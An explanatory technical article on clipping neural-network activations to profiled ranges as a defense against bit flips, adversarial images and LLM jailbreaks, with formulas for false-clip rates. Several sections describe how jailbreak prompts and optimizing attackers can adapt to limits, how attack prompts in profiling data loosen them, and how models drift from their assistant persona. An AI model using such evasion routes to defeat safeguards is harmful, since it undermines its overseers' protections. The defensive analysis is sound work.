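# Clipping neural-network activations to the range seen in training, as a defense against hardware faults, adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

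## What clipping does and what it is meant to stop

Clipping, or range restriction, keeps the numbers inside a neural network within set limits. An engineer runs the network on ordinary data, records the smallest and largest values these numbers take, and uses that record to set a lower and an upper limit. A few lines of code then replace any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. Researchers have proposed clipping as a defense against hardware faults, images altered to fool a classifier, inputs unlike the training data and, since late 2024, prompts that get a chatbot to answer what it should refuse. The arithmetic is nearly the same in each case, but the cause of the abnormal values differs, and how well clipping works depends largely on whether that cause can respond to the limits.

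### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, depend on the input. An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a score for each class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". The class with the highest score is its answer.

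The usual activation function in image networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(0, x). A neuron whose sum is −3 outputs 0, but one whose sum is three million outputs three million, because ReLU has no upper limit. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* that this lets a small disturbance in the input accumulate from layer to layer until the answer changes. The lack of an upper limit also lets damaged weights disrupt the network, and more abruptly. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) observed in *FT-ClipAct* that most weights are close to zero, so a single wrong bit in a leading position can make a weight enormous and produce very large activations.

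Language models use a different layout, the transformer. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers), then alternates attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers are ordinary layers of neurons that work on each position separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back into it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

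Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so an abnormal value written early can reach every later layer. The stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does. A trait such as "behaving like a helpful assistant" may therefore lie along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates. A vector's position along that direction, called its projection, is a single number, and an engineer can limit it just as well as the output of one neuron.

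### The clip function

For a value x and two limits, the function is

clip(x) = min(max(x, low), high)

Clipping raises any activation below the low limit to that limit, lowers any activation above the high limit to that limit, and leaves values in between unchanged. With limits of −2 and 6, the vector (−5, 1, 4, 9) becomes (−2, 1, 4, 6).

Clipping limits the size of an error but does not restore the correct value. *FT2*, a set of slides by Sun, Zhu and colleagues on protecting language models from hardware faults, gives an example with activations that normally range from −2 to 6. A fault changes a 1 to a 9, and clipping reduces the 9 to 6, so the error shrinks from 8 to 5. The slides instead replace the 9 with 0, which is closer to the correct value here. If the correct value had been 5, 6 would have been closer, and there is no way to tell from the clipped value which case applies.

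Partly correcting an error is often enough, because a classifier gives the right answer as long as the right class keeps the highest score. The method in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) relies on this by shrinking a large error to a size that the rest of the network can tolerate.

Some published methods replace an out-of-range value with the nearest limit, and others replace it with zero. Some set only an upper limit. One uses a smooth curve that bends values toward the limit instead of cutting them off at it.

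### Correcting a value, or raising an alarm

When an activation falls outside the limits, the code can respond in two ways. One is correction, in which the code replaces the value and continues the computation without human intervention or a second run. Chen and colleagues wanted this for self-driving cars, where by one estimate the vision system has 33 milliseconds per camera frame and a second run may come too late.

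An alarm reports that something is wrong without changing the computation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes such a monitor. For each class, it stores the range of every neuron in a chosen layer. If the network predicts a class but the activations fall outside that class's ranges, the monitor rejects the answer and outputs "do not know". In a small example from the paper, the layer has two neurons, and the training inputs of one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 in the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second.

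Suppose the network assigns a new input to that class, with activations of 0.20 and 0.60. The monitor rejects the input. A corrector with the same limits would change the activations to 0.04 and 0.39, and the network would answer as though the input were ordinary. Clipping is sensible if a chip fault caused the unusual values, but it is a bad response to a kind of object that was absent from the training data, because it removes the evidence that the object was unfamiliar.

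Alarms need something to act on them, such as a backup classifier, a second run or an emergency stop. A false clip, meaning a clip applied to a legitimate value, also does more harm in an alarm, which throws away a good answer, than in a corrector, which slightly changes one number. Some systems combine alarms and correction. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use one set of limits both to detect faults and to repair them. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, clip activations only to compute a score that better identifies unfamiliar images. Once an image passes the check, the classifier can use the original activations for its answer.

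A range check misses any harmful value that stays inside the limits. Henzinger and colleagues note that a point outside their monitor's recorded box certainly differs from everything used to build the box, but a point inside it may still come from an input that does not belong there. How well a range check works therefore depends on how often harmful values are extreme, which varies with what produces them.

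### Five causes of abnormal values

| Problem | What produces the abnormal value | Can the cause adapt to the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft errors | Radiation or electrical disturbance in a chip | No |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Things in the world that the training data lacked | No |
| Adversarial inputs | A person who optimizes small changes to an input | Yes, most easily with a copy of the model |
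| Jailbreaks | A person or program that writes prompts | Yes, but only through the prompt |
| Tampering | A person who can alter weights or training data | Yes, possibly before anyone sets the limits |

A soft error is a transient fault that changes one or more bits of a number. Geissler and colleagues list cosmic neutrons, alpha particles and electromagnetic leakage among the causes. The *FT2* slides of Sun and colleagues give an example in which flipping a single bit of a 16-bit number turns 0.0167 into 1,096. Flipping one of the trailing bits would barely change the number. Clipping works against faults because the flips that do damage are mostly the ones that produce enormous values, which a range check catches. A flip can also produce "not a number" (NaN), a code that is neither above nor below any limit, so the check has to test for it separately.

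Engineers call it silent data corruption when a fault changes the output and the system reports no error. In an example from the same slides, a language model reads a passage about schools in the Australian state of Victoria and is asked how many full-time teachers there are. The right answer is 63,519. With an injected fault, the model answers 1548, which is the passage's figure for public schools, and a reader who had not seen the passage would have no reason to doubt it.

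Such events are rare on any one chip, but large models use many chips for a long time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3, whose training used up to 16,000 GPUs, and *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect a training run every one to two weeks. That estimate concerns training, whereas Chen and colleagues studied finished models in use and assumed at most one fault per run. Real hardware faults are also more varied than a single random bit flip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) includes intermittent and permanent faults from manufacturing defects, aging circuits and aggressive voltage settings, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes errors that change several bits at once and cluster in space. Unlike an attacker's inputs, however, none of these faults are designed to keep values just under the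 clipping limit.

**Out-of-distribution inputs** are of a kind the model did not see in training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes them as different in meaning from the training data, so that the model should not try to classify them. An ordinary classifier, however, must pick one of its classes. These inputs are not designed to evade clipping, but their activations may still stay within the limits. In a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar images produced uneven activations with sharp peaks in the second-to-last layer, while early layers reacted to familiar and unfamiliar images in much the same way. An unfamiliar object that closely resembles a familiar one may produce no peak in any layer. Still, a detection rate measured on one set of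 unfamiliar images should hold up reasonably well on similar sets, since the images do not change in response to the detector.

**Adversarial inputs.** An attacker makes small changes to an image, often too small for a human to notice, and searches for ones that change the classifier's answer. Zantedeschi and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's structure and weights, from black-box attackers, who see only its inputs and outputs or work on a similar model. A white-box attacker can account for clipping when calculating the changes. The attack does not need extreme activations, because many small shifts within the clipping limits may be enough to make the wrong class score slightly higher than the right one. Zantedeschi and colleagues note that attackers can bypass many detectors because adversarial images lie close to ordinary data. Results on bit flips are therefore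 weak evidence of how well clipping stops attacks, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks from their study.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) sort the known methods into hand-written prompts, prompts that an optimization program refines step by step, prompts that another language model writes, and prompts rewritten by fixed rules. The attacker controls only text and cannot set an activation directly, which makes the search harder than it is with images. But a program that keeps whatever worked on the last attempt can adapt to clipping even if the attacker doesn't know the model uses it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their defense would lead to new attacks.

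Models also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that models drifted away from their usual assistant character when emotionally vulnerable users confided in them, or when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature. These users are not trying to get around clipping, so it could keep working in their conversations long after determined attackers had learned to avoid it.

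**Tampering** is an attack on the model itself, through its weights or its training data. Zantedeschi and colleagues treat it as a separate problem and assume that their attackers cannot alter the training data. Tampering is hard to stop with clipping whether it happens before or after profiling, the run on ordinary data that sets the limits. If it happens before, the limits are based on the altered model, so its altered activations count as normal. If it happens after, an attacker who can rewrite the weights can probably also rewrite the limits stored with them.

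### From bounded ReLU to activation capping

Researchers applied clipping to these problems one at a time. In 2017, Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed using the bounded ReLU, an existing variant of ReLU with a ceiling, to defend against adversarial images. In 2019, Hoang and colleagues addressed hardware faults with a version that sets values above the ceiling to zero. Ranger, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, sets out-of-range values to the limit instead and also covers some of the operations that follow the activation functions. ReAct used clipping to detect unfamiliar images in 2021. Methods for language models came later. Activation Boundary Defense, which Gao and colleagues published in December 2024, restricts outlying coordinates in a few layers to stop jailbreaks. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, limits the residual stream along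 the single direction that separates the model's assistant character from other roles. The most recent work tests how well such limits apply to data not used to set them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) compared the limits set using English data for one model, Qwen3-32B, with the model's normal state in 30 other languages. In all 30, the cap would have altered that state even without an attack.

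## How to choose the limits

An engineer first chooses which text to run through the model to record its activations. Limits recorded only on English text wrongly clip some normal values when the model processes other languages. The engineer must also decide how many values share a limit, how to turn the recorded values into a limit, how much margin to add, and what to put in place of an outlying value. For most of these decisions, reducing false clips means missing more faults or attacks. If the engineer uses the most common rule, clipping at the recorded maximum, they can calculate the rate of false clips in advance.

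### What to profile on, and how much

The profiling data should resemble what the model will meet in use. For image classifiers, the training set is the obvious source. Chen and colleagues sampled a fifth of it, and Geissler and colleagues took 143,000 images from ImageNet and 83,000 from a traffic-camera collection. Geissler and colleagues then checked that no test image pushed an activation past a limit when there was no fault, which is an easy check for anyone setting limits. But training has already fitted the weights to the training images, so activations on new images may spread a little differently. Hoang and colleagues used a small part of the validation set instead, which also suits a buyer whose supplier keeps the training data private.

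Representative data is harder to find for language models, because users can type anything and developers often do not release the training text. In *FT2*, Sun and colleagues tested limits taken from mismatched text. They took 50 reading-comprehension questions that the model OPT-6.7B answered correctly, then applied limits from chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems and translations. With no fault injected, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 percentage points. The exact size of the drop means little, because one wrong answer out of 50 changes the score by two points. However, a flipped bit made unprotected models give a wrong answer only 0.92% to 3.03% of the time, and most real runs contain no flipped bit. Limits from mismatched data could therefore cause more errors than they prevent.

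Profiling also takes time. Sun and colleagues needed 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, depending on the model and dataset. To avoid this, their method takes its limits from the first token of each answer.

More data can raise a recorded maximum but never lower it, so a larger profiling set brings fewer false clips but looser limits. A single unusual input can set the limit for all later ones. Looser limits make little difference for a bit flip that multiplies a value by thousands, but they matter more for jailbreaks, because an attack prompt left in the profiling data can raise the limits enough to let similar prompts through.

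### One limit per layer, per neuron or per direction

A single limit for a whole network would be useless in most layers. Geissler and colleagues recorded upper limits that ranged from 1 to 45 across the layers of one image network, ResNet-50, and from 20 to 360 across those of another, VGG-16. The simplest workable scheme therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each layer.

Neurons within the same layer can also have very different maximum outputs, as Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) found in *FitAct* when they plotted the maximum for every neuron in the second layer of VGG-16. If one neuron normally peaks at 2 and its neighbor at 40, a shared limit of 40 lets the first reach twenty times its usual maximum. FitAct therefore gives each neuron its own upper limit. With random flips in three of every million stored bits, ResNet-50 was 84.81% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,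 compared with 52.47% using the layer-wide limits of Hoang and colleagues. FitAct also tunes its limits differently, so some of the gain may come from the tuning rather than from giving each neuron its own limit.

Separate limits increased running time by 4.5% to 11% in those tests and memory use by up to 5.4%. The memory increase would be proportionally smaller in a language model. For a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, checked after each of 32 layers, storing two limits per coordinate at two bytes each takes half a megabyte, while the weights take gigabytes. False clips are a bigger drawback of separate limits than the added time and memory.

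When limits apply to single coordinates of the residual stream, the region of vectors they allow also depends on the stream's axes, which are partly arbitrary. A limit on the projection along one direction avoids this problem and changes only one number per token at each layer where it applies. But the engineer has to know which direction matters, and the limit does not stop harmful changes along other directions.

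### Maximum, percentile or learned limit

The recorded maximum is the cautious choice, because it leaves every profiling value unchanged. A percentile sets the limit lower, so that at the 99th percentile, for example, 1% of the profiling values lie above it. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a network that outputs a car's steering angle. The share of faults that threw the angle off by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% with the maximum to 0.27% with the 99.9th percentile. But the average steering error without any fault rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, and at the 98th percentile it reached 4.88.

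An engineer can search for the limit that works best instead of picking a percentile by hand. Hoang and colleagues start with the interval from zero to the recorded maximum and divide it into three equal parts. They measure accuracy under simulated faults with the limit set at each of the four boundaries, then repeat the search on the part of the interval around the best one. In their tests, the best limit was always below the recorded maximum.

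Ghavami and colleagues learn the limits by gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network itself. They freeze the weights, start each neuron's limit λ at its recorded maximum, and minimize

ordinary training loss + (ζ/N) × (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

where N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every limit down, and the ordinary loss pushes back wherever a lower limit would cost accuracy. For ResNet-50 this took 21 minutes, after 340 minutes of normal training.

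Their formula doesn't model faults, so it finds the tightest limits that ordinary data can tolerate, whatever the threat. Hoang and colleagues' search finds limits that suit the faults they simulated. Limits tuned to random bit flips may well be wrong for jailbreaks, because the harmful values in a jailbreak may be only slightly unusual.

### Adding a safety margin

When profiling data is scarce, the recorded maximum is too low, and a margin can make up for it. In *FT2*, Sun and colleagues took limits from a single token. Used as recorded, these limits clipped so many legitimate values that injected faults led to more wrong answers than with no protection. Multiplying the limits by 1.25 removed most of those errors. Factors up to 2.5 worked about as well, and the method uses 2.

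The factor had little effect on the result because damaging bit flips tend to overshoot by far more than a factor of two. It matters more for jailbreaks, because an attacker who can succeed with a value just under the limit benefits from any extra margin.

Multiplying the limits also works only when the range includes zero. If the projection along some direction normally lies between 40 and 60, doubling both limits gives 80 and 120, and clipping would then change every ordinary value. Extending the range on each side by a fraction of its width avoids this. For example, extending it by half the width gives limits of 30 and 70.

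### What to put in place of an outlying value

An activation outside the limits can be replaced with zero or with the nearest limit. Zero is a good guess after a bit flip, because most activations are small and the correct value probably was too. If the original value was correct but outside the limits, the nearest limit is the closest permitted number to it. The more often an engineer expects correct values to be clipped, the stronger the reason to use the limit.

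Geissler and colleagues found that setting out-of-range activations to zero protected image networks against damaged weights much better than setting them to the limit. But when Chen and colleagues tried zero on VGG-16, the network misclassified three of five images, so they kept the limit. In language models, most activations lie near zero, but a few legitimate ones run into the thousands. Setting one of these to zero would itself be a serious error, so Sun and colleagues clip to the limit in *FT2*.

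One scheme that Geissler and colleagues tested replaces an out-of-range value based on how far it exceeds the upper limit T, which indicates the likely cause. In the 32-bit format they used, flipping the leading exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸. Only that flip can push a value above 2⁶⁴T, and the original must have been below 2, so the scheme replaces the value with 0. It replaces values between 2T and 2⁶⁴T with 2, and values between T and 2T with T, since the originals in that last range were probably already large.

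A smooth function can replace the sharp cutoff. Gradient descent needs one, since it cannot adjust a limit at which the output jumps. The FitAct function, rewritten in an equivalent form, is

f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(s(x − λ))))

where s sets the steepness. With λ = 6 and s = 4, an activation of 5 becomes 4.91, 6 becomes 3, and 7 becomes 0.13. Values well above the limit go to zero, and values just below it shrink as well. Another smooth option is tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps every output between −1 and 1. It alters nearly all values, however, and Chen and colleagues had to train new networks in order to test it.

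*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) divides the number line into many intervals to catch wrong values that a single permitted range lets through. When the computer writes a value to memory, the system computes a short label for the value's interval and stores a few check bits from which it can later recover the label. If the value is in a different interval when the computer reads it back, the system replaces it with a representative value from the original interval, which limits the error to the width of that interval. A four-bit label can distinguish 16 intervals, and the check bits fit into space that graphics memory already reserves for error correction. The method protects values only while they are in memory. If an attacker's prompt or a faulty calculation produces a bad value, the system computes the label from that bad value and detects no error.

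### How often clipping hits a legitimate value

The rate of false clips at the recorded maximum follows from a short argument. Suppose an engineer records one activation of a neuron on each of n inputs, and then a new input arrives. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on setting prediction ranges from past data, call values exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If there are no ties, exactly one of the n + 1 values is the largest, and each is equally likely to be that one. So

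P(new value exceeds the recorded maximum) = 1/(n + 1)

If n recorded activations and a new one are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the recorded maximum and the same chance of falling below the recorded minimum, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ties, which occur in ReLU neurons that output 0 on many inputs, can only lower these probabilities.

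With a separate upper limit on each of m neurons, the expected number of false clips per input is

m/(n + 1)

If each neuron's upper limit is the largest value it reached on n profiling inputs, a new input from the same distribution will exceed an average of m/(n + 1) of the m upper limits. Correlation between neurons can concentrate the clips in fewer inputs, but it doesn't change this average. Clipping 4,096 coordinates after each of 32 layers gives m = 131,072. With n = 10,000, that is about 13 upper-limit clips per input, or about 26 clips in total if there are lower limits too. Reducing the average to one upper-limit clip per input takes about 131,000 profiling inputs, and reducing it to one per hundred inputs takes about 13 million.

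Setting one limit per layer reduces m from 131,072 to 32 and leaves n at 10,000. Each profiling input gives one maximum over the layer's 4,096 values, and the layer's limit is the largest of these 10,000 maxima. A new input crosses that limit with probability 1/10,001. The expected number of layers with a clip is 32/10,001, or 0.0032 per input, so at most about one input in 310 has any value clipped at an upper limit.

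One could instead count every pooled value, which makes n 40.96 million per layer and m 131,072. The result is again 0.0032, but this count wrongly assumes that all neurons in a layer are exchangeable. Counting inputs requires only that the inputs be exchangeable. Either way, pooling cuts false clips by a factor of about 4,096 because it gives most neurons a much looser limit than their own recorded values would justify.

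Chen and colleagues set limits for 13 layers from 186,056 real images. The formula predicts about 3.5 crossings of those limits in 50,000 new images, close to the 5 they counted.

The expected false-clip rate is an average over possible profiling sets, but an engineer has only one. If the n profiling inputs are independent, the chance that a neuron's actual false-clip rate exceeds r is (1 − r)ⁿ. With n = 10,000, there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 3 in 10,000, three times the average. The rate also doesn't measure how far new values exceed the old maximum, which may be slightly or by a factor of ten.

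### When the formula fails

Tokens from one prompt resemble each other, so they are not independent samples. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) treats such data as groups, and assumes that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the observations within each group are too. Prompts can be exchangeable, but the tokens within a prompt may not be, since the first token has no earlier text as context and the last has all of it.

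Suppose an engineer records 500 tokens from each of 20 prompts and sets each neuron's limit to the maximum recorded value. For a given neuron, a new prompt of the same length has a 1 in 21 chance of containing at least one token over the limit. Such a prompt may have one token over the limit or all 500, so the rate per token can be anywhere from 1 in 10,500 to 1 in 21. Having 10,000 recorded values per neuron therefore doesn't justify assuming a rate of 1 in 10,001 per token.

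A simple remedy, which *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes for grouped data in general, is to draw one observation from each group. If the engineer draws one random token from each of 10,000 prompts, the 13 clips calculated above occur per token, which makes about 6,500 over a 500-token prompt. If the engineer instead records each neuron's maximum over each whole prompt, about 13 neurons will clip at least once per prompt. These limits are much looser, and the estimate holds only for new prompts of similar length, because a longer prompt has more chances to exceed a limit.

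New topics and languages break the assumption more seriously. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that observations may be exchangeable within groups but not across them, which invalidates ranges set on one group and applied to another. Adding more English text to the profiling data would not fix a limit that fails on Korean. The usual solution is to set separate limits for each group, but then the system has to identify the language or topic before it clips. Using the widest limits across all groups avoids that step but weakens protection. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by choosing inputs unlike the profiling data, and the formula does not give the share of attacks that clipping will catch.

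### Why a percentile limit is a different intervention

The same ranking argument applies to percentiles. If the limit is the k-th smallest of n profiling values, a new value exceeds it with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). For the 90th percentile of 10,000 values, k is 9,000, so the probability is 1,001/10,001, or about a tenth. The table uses this formula for 131,072 neurons, each with its own limit and one value per input.

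| Upper limit | Profiling inputs | Chance that an ordinary value exceeds it | Expected clips per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10,000 | 0.01% | 13 |
| Maximum | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.13 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10,000 | 0.11% | 144 |
| 99th percentile | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1,324 |
| 90th percentile | 10,000 | 10% | 13,119 |
| 90th percentile | 1,000,000 | 10% | 13,107 |

When the limit is the maximum activation seen in profiling, false clips are a sampling error that shrinks as the profiling set grows. A 90th-percentile limit clips normal activations by design, so more data doesn't remove the false clips. Such a limit changes how the network computes on every input, so it needs the same kind of testing as a change to the model itself. *ReAct* (Sun et al.) uses the 90th percentile, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, and activation capping sets its limit at the 25th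 percentile along a single direction. Results obtained with these limits don't show that clipping at the maximum would have the same effect. Clipping at the maximum loses little accuracy, but a percentile limit may lose more.

### What to record when setting limits

Someone who wants to check or reuse a set of limits needs the following:

- The exact model version and number format. Fine-tuning the model or storing its weights at lower precision can shift the activations, so the limits need checking again afterwards.
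- The source of the profiling data, its topics and languages, and whether the model trained on it.
- The number of inputs, their length, and whether n counts images, prompts or tokens.
- The place in the network where clipping happens, and whether each limit covers a layer, a neuron or a direction. For a direction, keep the vector itself and the data that produced it.
- The rule behind the limits. For a percentile, note which values went into the pool; for a learned limit, note which faults or attacks the tuning used.
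- The margin, and whether it multiplies the limit or adds to it.
- The replacement for values above the range, below it and equal to NaN.
- The false-clip count that the formula predicts, next to the count on fresh inputs for each language and topic.
- The model's accuracy with clipping on and no fault or attack present.
- A checksum of the limits, stored where someone who can alter the weights cannot reach it.

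## How to correct bit flips in image networks

Most bit flips barely affect an image network. The few that change its answer usually produce a number far outside the normal range, so limits recorded on ordinary images catch them. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups showed that clipping to these limits prevents most of the wrong answers caused by single flips. Newer work suggests the method is useful in fewer cases, because the 8-bit number formats now common in deployed networks already have a similar effect.

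### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 16-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If e is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, and f the one that the fraction bits spell out, the value is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the leading exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. For both 1.0 and 1.5, e is 15, or 01111, and the same flip gives 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. The number 1.0 becomes infinity because its fraction bits are all zero, while 1.5 becomes NaN because its fraction bits are not.

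| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent, 1st (leading) | 32,768 |
| Exponent, 2nd | 0.00195 |
| Exponent, 3rd | 0.03125 |
| Exponent, 4th | 0.125 |
| Exponent, 5th | 1.0 |
| Fraction, 1st | 0.75 |
| Fraction, 10th | 0.5005 |

According to Ko and colleagues, flipping exponent bit p, counted from 0 at the low end, multiplies a number by 2^(2^p) if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by the same factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. Division can shrink the number almost to zero, so the error is never larger than the number itself, but multiplication can produce a far larger error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, flipping the leading exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any of the other fifteen possible flips leaves a value between −0.5 and 1.

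Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their leading exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes the weight much larger. When Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit among the 32-bit weights of ResNet-50, the network's answer became wrong for 1.8% of images, and the leading exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of those errors. Only one flip in 32 hits that bit, so more than half of the flips there made the answer wrong. Activations vary more in size, and in VGG-16 the leading bit caused only 39.7% of the errors from flipped activations.

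An image network can tolerate a few bit flips. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and activations of ResNet-50, stored in bfloat16, and saw no loss of accuracy up to one flip per billion bits. At one flip per hundred million bits, accuracy collapsed in some runs but stayed fairly high in most. At one per ten million, it fell to nearly zero in most runs. Language models failed at flip rates a hundred to a thousand times lower.

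Many experiments on clipping use fixed-point rather than floating-point numbers. In fixed-point, each bit stands for a set power of two and NaN does not exist. Ghavami and colleagues used one sign bit, 15 integer bits and 16 fraction bits. In that format, eleven of the 32 bits can each shift a value by 16 or more, whereas a small floating-point number usually has only one bit that can do this. Error rates measured in the two formats are therefore hard to compare.

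### Why shrinking an error is often enough

Chen and colleagues based Ranger on the observation that most operations in an image network are monotone, meaning that their output moves in only one direction as their input grows. ReLU is monotone, and so is multiplication by a fixed weight. If errors of 1,000 and 1 are each multiplied by a weight of 0.3, they become 300 and 0.3, and the larger error stays larger in the operations that follow. An error big enough to change the final answer was therefore usually big where it began. Clipping it there has roughly the same effect as moving the flip from a high-order bit to a low-order one, which networks tolerate well.

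This argument is approximate. A network adds up many paths with positive and negative weights, so errors can cancel, and even a small error can change the result when two classes have close scores. The argument also doesn't establish how small an error must be to leave the result unchanged. That depends on how far the top class leads the second, which varies from image to image, so only fault-injection tests can show whether the recorded limits are tight enough.

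### How Ranger places its limits

Ranger works on a finished network and needs no retraining:

1. Profile the network to find the lowest and highest output of each activation function. For VGG-16, the largest network in the tests, this took around an hour. Functions with built-in limits, such as tanh, need no profiling.
2. Clip the output of every activation function to its recorded range.
3. If the next operation is pooling or reshaping, clip its output to the same range. If the next operation joins the outputs of two activation functions, use the smaller of their low limits and the larger of their high limits.
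4. Leave the last layer alone. Its values feed directly into the answer, and clipping them did not help. In VGG-16 this layer holds 0.0047% of the values a fault could hit, so an engineer can afford to compute it twice and compare.

The third step is needed because a fault can occur after the activation function's clip. Chen and colleagues give the example of a ReLU capped at 10, followed by max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighboring values), a convolution and a second ReLU capped at 1,000. The inputs are 1 and 2, so pooling should output 2, but a fault adds 1,024 and makes it 1,026. The convolution copies this number into all n of its outputs. The second ReLU clips each copy to 1,000, so the next layer receives n values of 1,000 instead of 2.

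Max pooling outputs the largest of its inputs, so if the first ReLU's outputs are at most 10, the pooling outputs should be too. Clipping the pooling output to that limit turns 1,026 into 10 before the convolution can spread it. The same limit holds after averaging, which can't produce a number larger than its largest input, and after reshaping, which only rearranges the numbers. It doesn't hold after a convolution, which can add its inputs up to something much larger.

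An earlier defense replaced ReLU with tanh but lacked this step. It changed nothing in networks that already used tanh, so their error rate stayed the same. Those networks still made errors because faults also occur in the operations between one tanh and the next.

### What Ranger achieved

Chen and colleagues tested clipping on six classifiers, from a small network that reads handwritten digits to VGG-16, and on two networks that steer a car from camera images. For each network, they chose ten inputs that it handled correctly and ran 3,000 or 5,000 trials, each time flipping one random bit in the output of one operation. With 32-bit fixed-point numbers, clipping reduced the share of flips that caused silent data corruption in the classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%. With 16-bit numbers, the rate across all eight networks fell from 15.11% to 0.93%.

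In the steering networks, Ranger cut the error rate from 23.76% to 2.49%, averaged over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees for what counts as a wrong angle. The 23.76% is the average of a model from Comma.ai (24.98%) and a version of Nvidia's Dave model that the researchers retrained to output degrees (22.54%). In one trial, a flip changed the angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. The original Dave outputs radians, and Ranger lowered its error rate only from 20.42% to 7.35%. One radian is about 57 degrees, so a numerically small error in radians can still be a sharp turn.

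Steering is harder to protect than classification because the size of the output matters, not only which score is highest. For this reason, Ma and Bloom (2026) argue in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that clipping mainly protects classifiers and is poorly suited to regression (predicting quantities).

With no fault present, Ranger left the accuracy of seven of the eight networks unchanged and improved the eighth by 0.004 percentage points. It increased the amount of arithmetic by an average of 0.530%. Measured running time rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds per input.

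The usual alternative in safety-critical hardware is to compute everything three times and take a vote, which corrects any single fault but adds 200% overhead. Chen and colleagues also reimplemented a detector that reruns the network when it finds an unusual value. It caught 99.5% of harmful faults, compared with 97.05% for Ranger, but added 74.48% overhead. A system that can't tolerate the roughly 3% of harmful faults that Ranger misses still needs redundancy, at least for its most sensitive parts.

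### Flipped weights are harder to correct

A bit flip in an activation disappears when the next image arrives, but a flip in a weight stays until someone reloads the model. A flipped weight also damages more values at once, because a convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image. The outputs of one filter form a grid called a feature map, and one bad weight in the filter can corrupt the entire map.

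Hoang and colleagues studied this case in 2019, before Ranger, using their method, which sets activations above a tuned limit to zero. Ghavami and colleagues later tested that method on VGG-16 at three flips per million bits. The protected network had 61.63% accuracy, compared with 93.57% without faults. The unprotected network fell to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

In 2021 Geissler and colleagues compared five ways of replacing out-of-range values in three image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They injected one or ten bit flips at a time, only in the sign and exponent bits, which caused errors about four times as often as flips in any bit. With ten flips in the weights, unprotected networks gave wrong answers for at least half of the images.

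| Replacement for an out-of-range value | Errors left after weight faults | Errors left after activation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest limit (Ranger) | Many, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Few, except in AlexNet |
| Zero | About 1% or less | Under 0.5% |
| Zero, 2 or the limit, depending on size | About 1% or less | Under 0.5% |
| Average of the layer's undamaged feature maps at that position | About 1% or less | More when there are ten faults |
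| Value rescaled into the permitted range | Fewer than with Ranger | The most of the five |

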